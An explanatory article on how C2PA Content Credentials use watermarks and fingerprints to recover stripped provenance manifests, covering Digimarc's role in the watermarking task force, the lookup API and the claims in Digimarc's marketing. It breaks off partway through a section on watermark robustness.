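# Digimarc, C2PA and the use of watermarks to recover Content Credentials

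## Content Credentials and Digimarc's membership of C2PA

Content Credentials are signed records of where a digital file came from and what has happened to it since. The record for a photograph might name the camera that took it, the program that edited it and any AI system that generated part of it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes the technical standard for these records. The record is normally part of the file's metadata, which many platforms delete when a user uploads the file. One remedy is to hide a short identifier in the picture or sound itself, as a watermark, and use it to find a stored copy of the record. Digimarc, an American company that sells such watermarks, belongs to C2PA and has co-chaired its watermarking group with Adobe.

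### What a manifest holds and how it can be lost

C2PA's technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest. In version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), a manifest has three parts. The assertions are single statements about the file, such as which device captured it or which edits a program made. The claim lists those assertions along with a hash of each one, a short value computed from the assertion's data that changes if the data changes. The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim. If anyone later alters an assertion, it will no longer match its hash in the claim, and checking software can detect the mismatch.

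When a camera that supports the C2PA standard takes a photograph, it writes one assertion with details of the device, another with a thumbnail and a third with a hash of the photograph's data. It lists these assertions in a claim, signs the claim with a private key and embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the JPEG file as a manifest. The signer is whoever holds the certificate for that key. C2PA keeps a list of trusted authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software signers, so the signer will often be a device or software maker rather than the photographer. If someone edits the picture later, the editing program can add its own manifest and keep the old one as history.

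Validating Content Credentials, including their signature, shows whether the provenance data are well formed and free from tampering, but not whether they are true (C2PA, 2025). For example, a camera can produce a valid manifest for a photograph of a staged scene.

The hash of the photograph's data, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to one exact file. Checking software recomputes the hash from the file it receives, skipping the manifest's own bytes because the manifest is stored in the same file, and compares the result with the value in the manifest. If a website shrinks or recompresses the photograph, it writes a new file that may look identical but contains different bytes, so the hash no longer matches. The software cannot distinguish a harmless recompression from a doctored face by the hash alone, because both produce a mismatch.

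Deleting the metadata removes the assertions, claim and signature together, so no mismatch remains to reveal the change. In a JPEG, the manifest occupies its own segments, separate from the compressed image data, so a program can copy the image data and drop the rest without altering a pixel. Use of the standard is voluntary, so many files never had a manifest, and the stripped file looks like one of them. Digimarc's *How Digital Watermarks Strengthen C2PA Content Credentials* (2023) gives everyday examples of how this happens, such as uploading an image to a social network, sending a video through a messaging app, or editing a picture on a phone. Someone who wants to hide a file's origin can also strip the metadata on purpose with a simple online tool.

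In the same post, Digimarc warned that a malicious actor could swap one manifest for another, for instance to remove a label marking an image as AI-generated. The hard binding prevents the simplest swap, because a manifest copied from a different file will not match. However, someone could still strip the old manifest and sign a new one, which would then validate under the new signer's name.

A soft binding matches content to its manifest by way of the picture or sound, so that the match can survive resizing and re-encoding. C2PA recognises two kinds:

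- A watermark is an imperceptible signal added to the pixels or sound, here carrying a short identifier.
- A fingerprint is a short code computed from how the content looks or sounds, with nothing added to it.

C2PA does not allow a soft binding to replace a hard one, because fingerprints are not statistically unique and a watermark that survives editing cannot prove that nobody edited the file. A soft binding can be used to recover a manifest only if a copy of the manifest survives in an online store called a manifest repository. C2PA calls a Content Credential that can be recovered this way a Durable Content Credential.

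### Two organisations with similar names

C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which are often mentioned together, do different jobs. C2PA writes the specification, and the CAI supplies some of the requirements for it. The CAI is a community that Adobe founded in 2019. It promotes content provenance and supplies free open-source tools built on the C2PA standard. Membership is free, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Our members* puts the total at over 4,000. Parsons and Rosenthol's timeline for the web standards body W3C, in *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (2024), places C2PA's formation after the CAI's first gathering, of 50 organisations in San Jose.

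Organisations join C2PA by signing a membership agreement supplied by the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that provides a legal structure for standards projects. The agreement lists Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as the first steering committee, so Adobe had a founding role in both organisations. C2PA reports more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" with live applications of Content Credentials, but its member list has several hundred names.

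### Digimarc's business

Digimarc, of Beaverton, Oregon, had 110 full-time employees at the end of 2025. Its revenue that year was $33.9 million, down from $38.4 million in 2024, which Digimarc (2026) attributed mainly to three expired commercial contracts and a smaller budget from its central bank customers. According to Digimarc's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), a consortium of central banks supplied 41% of revenue under a contract that runs to the end of 2029. For nearly 30 years, Digimarc has developed and supported a system for them that deters digital counterfeiting of banknotes. Its commercial products use the same underlying watermarking technology.

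Provenance is one of Digimarc's ten product lines, which also include gift card security, recycling and leak detection. The first business risk listed in the company's annual report concerns retail theft and gift card fraud.

Digimarc has a commercial interest in a provenance standard that uses watermarks. Its chief executive, Riley McCormack, called for a formal watermarking standard in a statement to a US Senate forum. In October 2024 Digimarc (2024) advertised the first implementation of a watermark approved for use in version 2.1 of the C2PA standard, and on its website it sells a ["C2PA-compliant"](#) link to Content Credentials.

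In May 2026 Digimarc launched a service that attaches C2PA manifests to the output of AI agents and lets customers add its watermark if they need the record to last (Digimarc, 2026).

An open standard also helps Digimarc's rivals. The annual report lists fingerprinting and AI-built watermarks among competing technologies, and both can serve as soft bindings. Digimarc's *C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2024) still describes the goal as a "vendor agnostic" standard that would accept other companies' watermarks and open-source ones on equal terms.

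### Membership, tier and votes

Digimarc called itself "an active member of C2PA" in November 2023 and wrote in February 2024 that it had joined "a few years ago", but the exact date is unclear. In November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* page listed Digimarc as a Contributor Member, the lowest of three tiers. It is unclear whether Digimarc was ever in a different tier. Companies do change tiers. Intel, for example, sat on the first steering committee and is now a Contributor Member.

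Version 5.0.1 of the membership agreement sets out the rights of each tier.

| Tier | Working groups | Steering Committee | Supermajority votes | Members in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Member | All | One seat each | Yes | 11, including Adobe, Google and OpenAI |
| General Member | All | No seat | In working groups | 37, including Canon, Samsung and the Associated Press |
| Contributor | Those the Steering Committee designates | No seat | No | Several hundred, including Digimarc |

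The difference between C2PA's membership levels is partly financial. Steering and General Members must also join the Linux Foundation and sign a sponsorship agreement, but Contributors do not have to.

A Contributor can propose a first draft and argue for it, but it cannot vote. This matters less because C2PA's groups try to reach consensus before holding a vote. If they can't, a working group needs the support of three quarters of its eligible Steering and General Members, counting only those that attended at least half of the last four meetings. A finished draft then goes to the Steering Committee for final approval.

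Each working group picks its own chair, and the agreement does not reserve the post for any membership tier. The agreement has no rules for task forces, which are smaller groups. Parsons and Rosenthol listed eight of them in August 2024, including Watermark. Digimarc's co-chairmanship of the Watermark task force is therefore consistent with its place on the member list. As co-chair, Digimarc helped set the agenda and prepare the text. Adobe, the other co-chair, also had a seat on the committee that approves the final specification. If Digimarc was already a Contributor in 2024, it had no formal vote during either drafting or final approval.

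### What the patent terms cover

Digimarc reported about 720 patents and pending applications at the end of 2025, so its patent obligations matter to anyone who builds on the C2PA standard. A Contributor member that joins a working group takes on the same licensing duty as a Steering Member.

C2PA chose W3C's patent rules for its technical working group. Those rules (W3C 2004) require participants to license their "Essential Claims" royalty-free to everyone, including non-members. A patent claim is essential only if nobody can implement the normative parts of the standard without infringing it. The normative parts are the architectural and interoperability requirements, including optional features unless the text marks them as informative. W3C's *Patent Policy* (2017) keeps this definition. The C2PA agreement also allows a participant to withhold a particular patent by giving written notice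 before the specification becomes final.

This duty probably doesn't extend to Digimarc's own watermark, though this is a reading of the text and not a ruling by C2PA or a court. A manifest need not contain a soft binding. If it does, the specification calls for the name of an algorithm, which should come from a separate C2PA list, but leaves how that algorithm works to its owner. An implementer can choose another vendor's watermark or a fingerprint. Verimatrix, another Contributor Member, has a video watermark on the same list. Because there are alternatives, a patent on how Digimarc embeds or detects its signal is hard to call essential. A later W3C text, *DRAFT W3C Patent Policy, based on WHATWG IPR Policy*, is consistent with this reading, as it makes an explicit exception for technology "developed elsewhere and merely incorporated by reference".

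The answer could be different for a patent on the general method. If Digimarc held a claim covering steps that every program must take to record a watermark in a manifest or to request the matching manifest from a repository, the claim could well be essential, because those steps are part of the specification. Digimarc would then have to license it for free unless it had given notice in time. Digimarc might reply that programs can avoid the claim by using a fingerprint instead of a watermark.

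In Insider Monkey's *Digimarc Corporation (NASDAQ:DMRC) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, Joel Meyer of Digimarc told investors that it was too early to know how far the C2PA standard would go in specifying a watermarking technology. Version 2.3 uses a list of named algorithms, which leaves Digimarc in control of its core patents. Under this approach, C2PA's terms don't protect a rival on the list if its watermark uses a method that Digimarc has patented. Companies that want to use Digimarc's watermark need its permission, on terms it sets. In February 2024, Digimarc was offering its embedding and detection tools free to device makers, chip makers and content creation platforms.

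## How a watermark leads back to a deleted manifest

Suppose a reporter publishes a photograph with Content Credentials, a social network deletes the manifest, and a reader wants to know where the picture came from. The watermark in the picture holds only a number, which the reader's browser uses to look up a stored copy of the manifest.

| Step | Who runs it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
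| 1. Watermark | The reporter's editing program or a watermark company's tool | The finished photo and a new identifier | A photo with the identifier in its pixels |
| 2. Sign | The same program | The watermarked photo and its history | A photo with a signed manifest |
| 3. Store | A manifest repository | A copy of the manifest and the identifier | A record linking the two |
| 4. Upload | The social network | The signed photo | A smaller photo with a watermark but no manifest |
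| 5. Detect | The reader's browser | The network's copy of the photo | The watermark's type and identifier |
| 6. Look up | The repository's web service | The type and identifier | The stored manifest |
| 7. Check | The browser and the reader | The manifest and the photo | A decision about whether to trust the photo |

### Watermarking and signing the photo

A program has to add the watermark before signing the photo because the watermark changes the pixels. C2PA lets the program exclude only the manifest and other metadata from the hard binding's hash. If the reporter's program signed the photo first, adding the watermark would make the hash no longer match, and the photo would fail validation before anyone uploaded it.

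Often the photo already has a manifest from the camera, and after watermarking, the hash in that manifest no longer matches the photo either. C2PA's lighter "update manifest" can add statements to a file only if the content has not changed, so the program writes a full new manifest with a new hash and keeps the camera's manifest as history. The reporter can also leave this to a watermark company, whose tool watermarks the signed photo and signs it again with a new manifest.

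Two entries in the new manifest record the watermark. The first is an action called `c2pa.watermarked.bound`, which sits in the list of edits and means that a program inserted a watermark to serve as a soft binding. C2PA requires a second entry to go with it, the soft binding assertion, which holds the details. Its fields appear in *c2pa 0.85.1*, a software library for the Rust programming language, and in code that Google (2026) wrote for version 2.4 of the specification:

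- `alg` is the name and version of the watermark algorithm, for example `com.adobe.trustmark.P`.
- `blocks` is a list with at least one item. Each item has a `value`, which is the identifier in the algorithm's own format, and a `scope`, which is the part of the content it applies to.
- `name` is an optional description in plain words.
- `alg-params` holds any settings the algorithm needs.
- `pad` and `pad2` are zeros that reserve space in the file.
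- `bindingMetadata`, which only Google's code includes, holds a description, a contact and a web link for the algorithm or its maker.

A still photo needs only one block, but a video can have several, each with a start and end time in milliseconds. The Rust library's test uses a clip of about four minutes, with one value for the first 133 seconds and another for the rest.

### Why the watermark holds only an identifier

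An invisible watermark can hold very little data. Adobe's developer guide, *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, includes a sample value from TrustMark, Adobe's open-source image watermark. The sample decodes to 68 bits, or eight and a half bytes. It uses BCH_4, an error-correction setting that reserves some of the watermark's capacity for check bits so that the detector can repair a few damaged bits.

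A 68-bit identifier has 2^68 possible values, or about 2.95 × 10^20. If programs picked identifiers at random, two photos could receive the same one long before the values ran out. When the chance of at least one clash among *n* photos is small, it is roughly *n*² / (2 × 2^68). The chance is about 0.17% for a billion photos and reaches one half at around 20 billion. A repository can avoid clashes by refusing any identifier already in use.

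Shorter identifiers are likely to clash after far fewer files. The company BlockFact uses a 32-bit key taken from a hash, according to its entry in C2PA's list of algorithms. If those keys are effectively random, the chance that at least two files share a key reaches one half after about 77,000 files. A lookup can still work after a clash, because it can return several manifests and the reader can compare their thumbnails with the photo.

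A manifest is far larger than any of these payloads. An example in version 2.3 of the specification sets aside 4,213 bytes for a manifest, nearly 500 times what the TrustMark sample holds. Some newer watermarks carry 256 bits (32 bytes), which is still too little for a typical digital signature.

Even a watermark with more capacity could not hold the manifest, because the manifest contains a hash of the watermarked photo, which the program can compute only once the watermark is in place. The program therefore has to choose the identifier first and link the finished manifest to it afterwards.

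Digimarc does not give its watermark's payload size in its entry on the list or in *C2PA 2.1* (2024), the company's blog post describing its recovery service.

### Storing the copy and losing the original

Next, the reporter's program sends a copy of the manifest to a repository, so that the identifier leads somewhere.

A watermark company, a software maker or a group of news organisations can each run its own repository, and there is no central one. Every manifest has its own identifier, separate from the number in the pixels, and a repository mainly serves to link the two.

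C2PA recommends letting creators choose whether to store a copy of a manifest, and letting them redact it or take it down later. A newspaper might keep a detailed manifest for its archive and release a version without the photographer's details. The watermark can still lead readers to an earlier manifest that contains the details the newspaper removed.

The reporter then posts the photo. The social network makes a smaller version and drops the metadata, including the manifest. Digimarc gave X as an example of a platform that does this. The watermark is part of the picture, so it remains in the smaller version, though weakened. Digimarc wrote in a post that its watermark withstands cropping, rotation and resizing, but gave no figures there.

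### The list of approved algorithms

The reader's browser now has a photo with no manifest. Each company hides its watermark differently, so a detector for one generally can't read another. C2PA keeps a public list of watermark and fingerprint algorithms so that programs at least use the same names for them.

An entry has a number, a name, a type (watermark or fingerprint), the kinds of media the algorithm works on, a description, a date, a contact address and a web link. Some entries also have the address of a lookup service. The entry does not contain the detector, so a developer has to get it from the algorithm's owner or from open-source code.

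Digimarc's entry is number 1, named `com.digimarc.validate.1`. It covers images, audio, video and text, and dates from 17 May 2024. Its web link leads to a Digimarc product page.

The list had 57 entries when C2PA added the newest one, dated 28 October 2026. Of these, 48 are watermarks and nine are fingerprints. Adobe owns seven of the entries, Microsoft two and Digimarc one. More than half of the 57 date from 2026.

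Developers submit entries to the list through GitHub, and C2PA's Technical Working Group approves or rejects them. The group can also remove entries that are malicious or break the rules. The criteria in C2PA's *Soft Binding Algorithm List* are mostly administrative. The entry must follow the right format, its links must work, and the person submitting it must belong to the company that owns the algorithm or help maintain its open-source code. The algorithm must also be able to embed or extract an identifier for recovering manifests.

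None of the criteria sets a minimum for how much editing a watermark must survive, or a limit on how often a detector may report a watermark that isn't there. One listed fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash, the same fragile kind that hard bindings use. Another entry points to a demonstration service that signs manifests with test certificates, which ordinary checking software won't trust. A place on the list therefore means that C2PA recognises the name, and isn't evidence that the watermark works well.

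### How the browser picks a detector

Twenty-seven of the listed watermarks work on images. Trying every detector on every picture would be slow for a browser, and many of the detectors are proprietary.

C2PA describes three ways to narrow the search. The simplest is for a company's tool to look only for that company's watermark. The second is to sort algorithms by use, such as news photography, and run only those in the right category. Under C2PA's guidance, the list is supposed to include category tags for this purpose, but none of its 57 entries has one.

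The third way is to add a second watermark that serves only to identify the first. C2PA calls this a signposting watermark. It could carry the number of an entry on the list, such as 1 for Digimarc. Six bits would be enough for every number now in use. The browser needs only the signpost detector built in, and loads another detector only when it finds a number it recognises.

Adobe and Digimarc demonstrated in 2025 how a watermark can lead back to a deleted manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes how the creator's software puts two watermarks in an image. One contains an identifier, and the other, made with TrustMark, indicates which company's technology carries that identifier. A browser extension reads the TrustMark watermark with open-source code, loads the matching detector to read the identifier,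 and fetches the Content Credentials from that company.

The companies tested this in Digimarc's open-source Chrome extension and in Adobe's extension, and both displayed the recovered credentials. This helps users, who would otherwise have to guess which company's extension to install before checking a picture.

The account of the demonstration includes no measurements, such as the number of images, the share of watermarks that the extensions detected, or the rate of false detections. It also leaves open whether two watermarks in one picture weaken each other or make the changes to the picture easier to see. The signpost also adds a point of failure. If compression destroys the TrustMark signal but not Digimarc's, a browser that relies on the signpost will not look for Digimarc's watermark. Only the two companies that co-chaired the watermarking task force took part, so the demonstration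 could not show how easily a third company could join.

### Asking for the manifest

Once the browser has the identifier, it needs the address of a lookup service. It can have the address built in or get it from the algorithm list. C2PA also allows a shared directory that matches each identifier to an address.

Only nine of the 57 entries include an address, and neither Digimarc's entry nor any of Adobe's is among them. An independent browser maker could learn from the list that both companies' watermarks exist, but it would have to ask the companies or check their documentation to find out where to send the identifiers.

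The Soft Binding Resolution API sets out the requests that the browser can make:

| Request | What the browser sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `/matches/byBinding` | The algorithm's name and the watermark's value | Identifiers of matching manifests |
| `/matches/byContent` | The image file, with an optional algorithm name and hint | Identifiers of matching manifests |
| `/matches/byReference` | The image's web address | Identifiers of matching manifests |
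| `/manifests/{manifestId}` | One manifest identifier | The manifest |

The first three requests are alternative ways to search. With `byBinding`, the browser reads the watermark and sends only the result, so the picture stays on the reader's device. With `byContent`, the browser uploads the picture and the service reads the watermark. This suits a browser that lacks the right detector, but it uses more bandwidth and reveals the picture to the service. With `byReference`, the service downloads the picture from the web.

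All three requests return manifest identifiers, not manifests. By default, C2PA limits `byBinding` and `byContent` to ten results. The browser then uses the fourth request to download only the manifests it wants, which saves time because manifests can be large. It normally receives the latest manifest and the earlier ones that record the file's history, but it can ask for just the latest. Another request returns the names of the algorithms the service supports.

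Adobe's live service combines two of these approaches. In its example, a developer reads the TrustMark identifier on their own computer, then uploads the whole image through `byContent` with the identifier attached as a hint. The request specifies a fingerprint algorithm, so the service can also search by the image's appearance. The reply contains a manifest identifier and the address of a separate Adobe server that holds the manifest. The developer needs an access key from Adobe to make the first request.

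### Checking the result and spotting a swapped manifest

The browser can still check the signature on the recovered manifest, but the hard binding will not match the social network's smaller version of the picture. A valid signature alone does not show that the manifest belongs to that picture.

For that reason C2PA recommends a further check. In the simplest one, the reader compares the picture with the thumbnail in the manifest. Software can make a similar comparison with a stored fingerprint, which also helps against watermarks copied from another picture.

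The same lookup can also show when someone has replaced a manifest. In one of C2PA's examples, a citizen journalist films civil unrest, signs the video and stores a copy of the manifest. Years later, another person removes the manifest, signs a new one and presents the video as footage of recent events. The new manifest validates, so checking the file alone doesn't reveal the replacement.

A news producer who doubts the video looks up its soft binding and finds the original manifest. The two manifests have different signers, and the original has an earlier timestamp. If that timestamp comes from an independent time-stamping authority, it is strong evidence that the video existed before the recent events. The person who swapped the manifest can write any date into the new one, but can't get a trusted timestamp for a past date.

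This works only if the software looks for a watermark even when a valid manifest is already attached. A browser that checks only files without a manifest would accept the false manifest. An attacker can also defeat the comparison by replacing both the watermark and the manifest, in which case the signer's name may be the only clue left.

The attached and recovered manifests can differ without fraud. A picture editor who crops the reporter's photo, for example, will sign a new manifest and should keep the old one inside it as history. C2PA advises against replacing a manifest outright, but accepts that a publisher might do so to remove details of how a photo was taken and edited. A person will often have to decide whether the attached manifest includes the recovered one or is consistent with it.

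A newsroom's software can put a recovered manifest back into a photo's file by adding it to a new manifest as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for earlier material that went into a file. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the ingredient record has one field for whether a soft binding matched and another for the algorithms that found the manifest. Later readers can then see that the photo had lost its manifest and that a watermark was used to recover it.

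## How watermark recovery entered the C2PA specifications

C2PA described using a watermark to find a lost manifest before Digimarc began promoting the idea publicly. But C2PA had no approved watermark and no standard way to look up the manifest. It added both in 2024 and 2025, after Digimarc and Adobe began co-chairing its watermarking task force.

### What version 1.0 already contained

C2PA published version 1.0 of its specification in January 2022. Its glossary defined a soft binding as either a fingerprint or a watermark, and gave "to store a reference to a manifest" as one use of a watermark. The definition of a watermark included both visible and hidden marks. By version 2.3, a watermark had to be invisible to count as a soft binding.

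Version 1.0 also covered recovery. If someone removed a file's manifest and a copy of the manifest survived in an online store, software could use a soft binding to match the file to that copy. However, C2PA required every soft binding to use an algorithm from an approved list, and the list was empty, so strictly speaking no manifest could include one. C2PA was evaluating candidates, but the only one it named was the International Standard Content Code, which is a fingerprint and not a watermark.

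C2PA also wanted each version of an algorithm to have its own name in future entries on the list, and each entry to refer to documentation that would let other people identify and use the algorithm. The current list follows the naming rule, but its documentation is uneven.

An early draft of C2PA's guidance for software developers went further and included an example of recovering a manifest with a watermark. The draft is undated but probably comes from the second half of 2021, because it links to a chat message from July 2021 and C2PA published its first guidance alongside version 1.0. In the example, a news company called Acme puts a watermark with a unique identifier into a freelancer's photograph and stores the manifest. Acme's older production software strips the manifest from the file. At the last stage, newer software reads the watermark, finds the stored manifest and adds it to a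 new one.

The draft also contained several recommendations that later became part of the Soft Binding Resolution API:

- Lookup services should share a standard protocol for receiving queries and returning manifests.
- Each service should announce which kinds of soft binding it accepts.
- The reader's own device should compute the soft binding.

This was advice and not part of the standard, and C2PA had not yet written the protocol.

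### Digimarc's campaign in late 2023

On 1 November 2023, Digimarc published a video of its watermark working with C2PA manifests. In a post with the video, Digimarc acknowledged that the specification already suggested soft bindings, but called the suggestions "non-normative (at least for now)", meaning developers did not have to follow them. This was a fair description of the lookup process, but the rule about approved algorithms was formally binding, although it had no practical use while the list of approved algorithms was empty.

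Three weeks later, Digimarc's chief executive, Riley McCormack, submitted his statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. McCormack (2023), in *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks*, argued that companies were using the word "watermark" for technologies that did not deserve it. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to write a standard, and he did not mention C2PA. He listed five characteristics that a trustworthy watermark must have:

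- **Covert and machine readable:** Software can read the watermark, and people almost always can't see or hear it.
- **Immutable:** Nobody can change the information once it is part of the file.
- **Ubiquitous:** The watermark can cover the whole file, which makes it harder to damage or remove.
- **Redundant:** Software can still detect the watermark after significant damage to the file.
- **Secure:** The watermark carries its information in encrypted form and does not use open-source technology.

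McCormack gave no thresholds for any of these criteria, such as how much damage a watermark should survive. The criteria are Digimarc's own definition of a good watermark, and the last one would rule out open-source competitors such as Adobe's TrustMark.

C2PA's criteria for its list are mostly administrative, and it did not adopt the five characteristics as conditions. C2PA has also described an attack in which someone makes a watermark unreadable and adds another, which is hard to reconcile with calling watermarks immutable.

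Digimarc soon softened its position on open source. It called for a "vendor agnostic" standard in February 2024 and accepted TrustMark as the signpost in its 2025 demonstration with Adobe.

On 30 November 2023, Digimarc released an open-source extension for the Chrome browser. It looked for manifests in the images on a web page, checked their signatures and certificates, and marked images that had Content Credentials. Digimarc (2023) called it the first of its kind. The extension used a software library from the Content Authenticity Initiative. At launch it could not use a watermark to recover a manifest, but Digimarc was developing that feature.

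McCormack had also argued that phones, computers and televisions should add and detect watermarks themselves, because some websites and AI companies would never do so. If manufacturers agreed, he wrote, a software update could bring the technology to billions of devices within weeks. On 4 January 2024, Digimarc (2024) offered device makers, chip makers and content creation platforms free access to its tools for embedding and detecting watermarks. It presented the offer partly as a way to protect C2PA manifests. In the announcement, Digimarc named no company that had accepted the offer and gave no price for storing or looking up manifests.

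### The task force and the new versions

In February 2024, Digimarc wrote that it was co-chairing a "new watermark work group" with Adobe. It said work on adding watermarks to the standard had begun a few months earlier, which puts the start in late 2023, around the time of Digimarc's public campaign. By August 2024, Digimarc was calling the group a task force.

| Version | Date | Main changes for watermark recovery |
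|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2022 | Soft bindings, with an empty list of approved algorithms |
| 2.0 | January 2024 | An action recording that someone added a watermark |
| 2.1 | September 2024 | Revised soft bindings, a working algorithm list and a proposed lookup API |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A full API supplement and fields that record a recovery |
| 2.3 | December 2025 | More specific watermarking actions and validation rules for soft bindings |

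C2PA's summaries of the two versions from 2023, 1.3 and 1.4, mention neither watermarks nor soft bindings.

Most of the changes in version 2.0 concerned trust. C2PA created its own list of trusted certificate issuers and removed the parts of the standard that identified people and organisations. It also added an action, `c2pa.watermarked`, which gave editing software a standard way to record that it had added a watermark. The action takes up a single line among the other changes, and Digimarc called it "only the starting point".

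**Version 2.1** made soft bindings usable. C2PA still required every soft binding to use a listed algorithm, but the list now had entries. Digimarc's entry dates from May 2024, four months before C2PA published the final text. In August, Parsons and Rosenthol reported that C2PA had sent version 2.1 to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for fast-track approval.

In a post that month, Digimarc credited the task force with three "building blocks": a standard way to record a watermark, the algorithm list and the lookup API. Version 1.0 had already introduced the soft binding assertion, and version 2.0 the watermarking action. The list and the API were the larger additions in version 2.1, because they let one company's software find a manifest through another company's watermark.

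C2PA published a document for the API under version 2.1, calling it "a proposed API", and issued a fuller one as an official supplement with version 2.2. Both documents carry the number 1.0.0 and contain the same main requests. This is consistent with both Digimarc's presentation of the API as part of 2.1 and C2PA's version history, which lists it as new in 2.2.

The optional hint for `byContent` searches first appears in the later document. Neither document includes the `byReference` request, so C2PA must have added it afterwards.

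Version 2.2 came out in May 2025. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe announced it to a W3C group on 5 May (Rosenthol, 2025). Besides the API supplement, it added the ingredient fields that show when software has used a soft binding to recover a manifest.

The supplement also has six examples, three more than the early guidance. In one new example, an illustrator uses an AI tool to make a picture of a monument destroyed by a flood. Someone else takes a screenshot and posts it as real news on sites that strip manifests. The watermark survives, and a reader's browser uses it to find the manifest and label the picture as AI-generated.

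In **version 2.3**, C2PA added validation procedures for soft bindings. Version 2.1 had specific validation steps for several other kinds of assertion, including actions and ingredients, but for a soft binding assertion, a program only had to check that nobody had altered it, as it did for every assertion. In version 2.3, C2PA also divided the watermarking action into more specific ones, such as `c2pa.watermarked.bound`. The version history dates these changes to December 2025, but the published document is dated January 2026.

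By July 2026 the current version was 2.4, the one for which Google's code includes the `bindingMetadata` field.

### Where "durable" came from

People connected with Adobe were using the phrase "Durable Content Credentials" before C2PA published version 2.1. On 20 August 2024, Parsons and Rosenthol showed W3C members a slide with that title. The slide shows a browser detecting an invisible watermark and recovering the stripped credentials from the cloud. It links to a post on the subject from the Content Authenticity Initiative's website, so the phrase is at least slightly older than the presentation.

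Digimarc had described the same idea in different words. It wrote of a "robust and bidirectional link" between a file and its manifest in November 2023, and of a "more persistent link" in February 2024. It called the link "durable" in its post of 27 August 2024, a week after the W3C presentation. The timing suggests that the name came from Adobe's side, but doesn't show who had the idea first.

The meaning of the phrase varies. The Content Authenticity Initiative's post about the joint demonstration used it for Content Credentials combined with a watermark. C2PA's formal definition in version 2.3 is broader, requiring at least one soft binding that can lead to the manifest in a repository, so a fingerprint would be enough.

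C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes combining signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint. C2PA combines them because any one of them can fail on its own. Adobe's lookup service can similarly search with a fingerprint and a TrustMark identifier together.

Digimarc also lists three parts, which it calls the "three pillars" of strong Content Credentials, but its three are digital signatures, manifests and watermarks. Every manifest contains a signature, so the first two are really one layer. The list leaves out fingerprints, which compete with Digimarc's product, though Digimarc acknowledges in the same post that the C2PA lookup API works with them too.

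If a file has lost both its manifest and its watermark, a service using the three-part approach can still search for the record by the picture's appearance, whereas Digimarc's three pillars provide no way to find it.

### Digimarc's claim to be first

On 8 October 2024, Digimarc described Digimarc Validate, its service for protecting digital files, as "the industry's first implementation of digital watermarking technology approved for use" in C2PA 2.1.

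The release did not explain what "approved" meant. It most likely referred to Digimarc's place on the algorithm list, since version 2.1 allows only listed algorithms to create soft bindings. The word is accurate in that sense, but a customer could wrongly take it to mean that C2PA had tested the watermark. C2PA's conformance programme, which assesses products that create or check Content Credentials, did not begin until June 2025 and still has no category for watermark algorithms.

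Digimarc's claim to be first is harder to settle, and no independent body appears to have checked it. Near the top of its August post, Digimarc described itself as "launching" the first standard implementation, but further down it wrote that it was still building the recovery process into Validate. By then, Parsons and Rosenthol had already presented the recovery of stripped credentials through a watermark, so Digimarc was not the first to show watermark recovery in public that year. It may still have been the first to sell a product that followed the version 2.1 rules, because it is unclear from the slide whether the software behind the earlier presentation followed them.

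The release also described the recovery process as "now standardized", which was somewhat premature. Version 2.1 included the rules for recording a watermark, but C2PA still called the lookup API a proposal.

Two copies of the release quote Dom Guinard, then Digimarc's vice president of innovation, differently. In the copy on Digimarc's website, he recommends using the company's watermark "in conjunction with C2PA 2.1". In the copy that Digimarc distributed through the press release service Business Wire, he praises "the integration of our digital watermarking technology into C2PA 2.1".

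The website's wording is more accurate. Readers of the Business Wire version could think Digimarc's watermark is part of the standard, but C2PA only lists it as one of the algorithms people may use. In its July 2026 guidance, C2PA wrote that people often confuse its specification with watermarking and fingerprinting, and that the specification is "distinct" from both.

### Who deserves the credit

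C2PA's version histories do not record which company proposed each change, so individual rules cannot be attributed to Digimarc or Adobe. The two companies jointly led the task force that produced the list and the API, and other members may have contributed.

The examples in C2PA's documents suggest that watermarks became more central to its existing design during the task force's work. In the early guidance, a reader finds a photo stripped of its manifest on social media and recovers the manifest with a fingerprint, a soft binding that the browser computes from the picture. In the C2PA supplement for version 2.2, the photographer adds an invisible watermark and the reader's browser detects it. The Acme example, which used a watermark from the start, is almost the same in both documents.

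Adobe is more likely than Digimarc to have shaped the early design, because it was a founding member of C2PA and sat on the steering committee, but that doesn't show that Adobe wrote the passages on soft bindings. Digimarc's part in version 1.0 is unknown because it is unclear when the company joined. Adobe supplied TrustMark for the joint demonstration.

Digimarc's clearest individual contributions are outside the text of the standard. It argued publicly for combining watermarks with manifests, released a free browser extension, put its own watermark on the list as entry number 1 and built a commercial product around the new rules. Its campaign may also have encouraged C2PA to act. The watermarking action appeared about two months after the November 2023 demonstration, but Digimarc says the work began around the time of the demonstration, so the timing alone can't show that the demonstration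 led to the action.

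## Where watermark recovery fails and how far it is used

C2PA's security guidance states that the standard itself does not protect against the complete deletion of a manifest, and refers developers to soft bindings and repositories instead. These can also fail, because a watermark can be lost, appear in the wrong picture or lead to a manifest that software no longer accepts.

### Lost and removed watermarks

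Digimarc claims that its watermark withstands cropping, rotation and resizing but gave no figures to support this, and no independent measurements of it appear to be public. The available numbers are for other companies' watermarks.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that holds 256 bits. They put it in 500 AI-generated images, altered the images in three ways and measured how many bits a detector still read correctly. One of the alterations imitated a screenshot shared on social media by shrinking each image to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again. The accuracy they report for the worst image in each test works out as follows:

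| Change to the image | Wrong bits in the worst image, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| JPEG compression at quality 80 | 7 |
| 10% crop, then resizing | 25 |
| Simulated screenshot | 24 |

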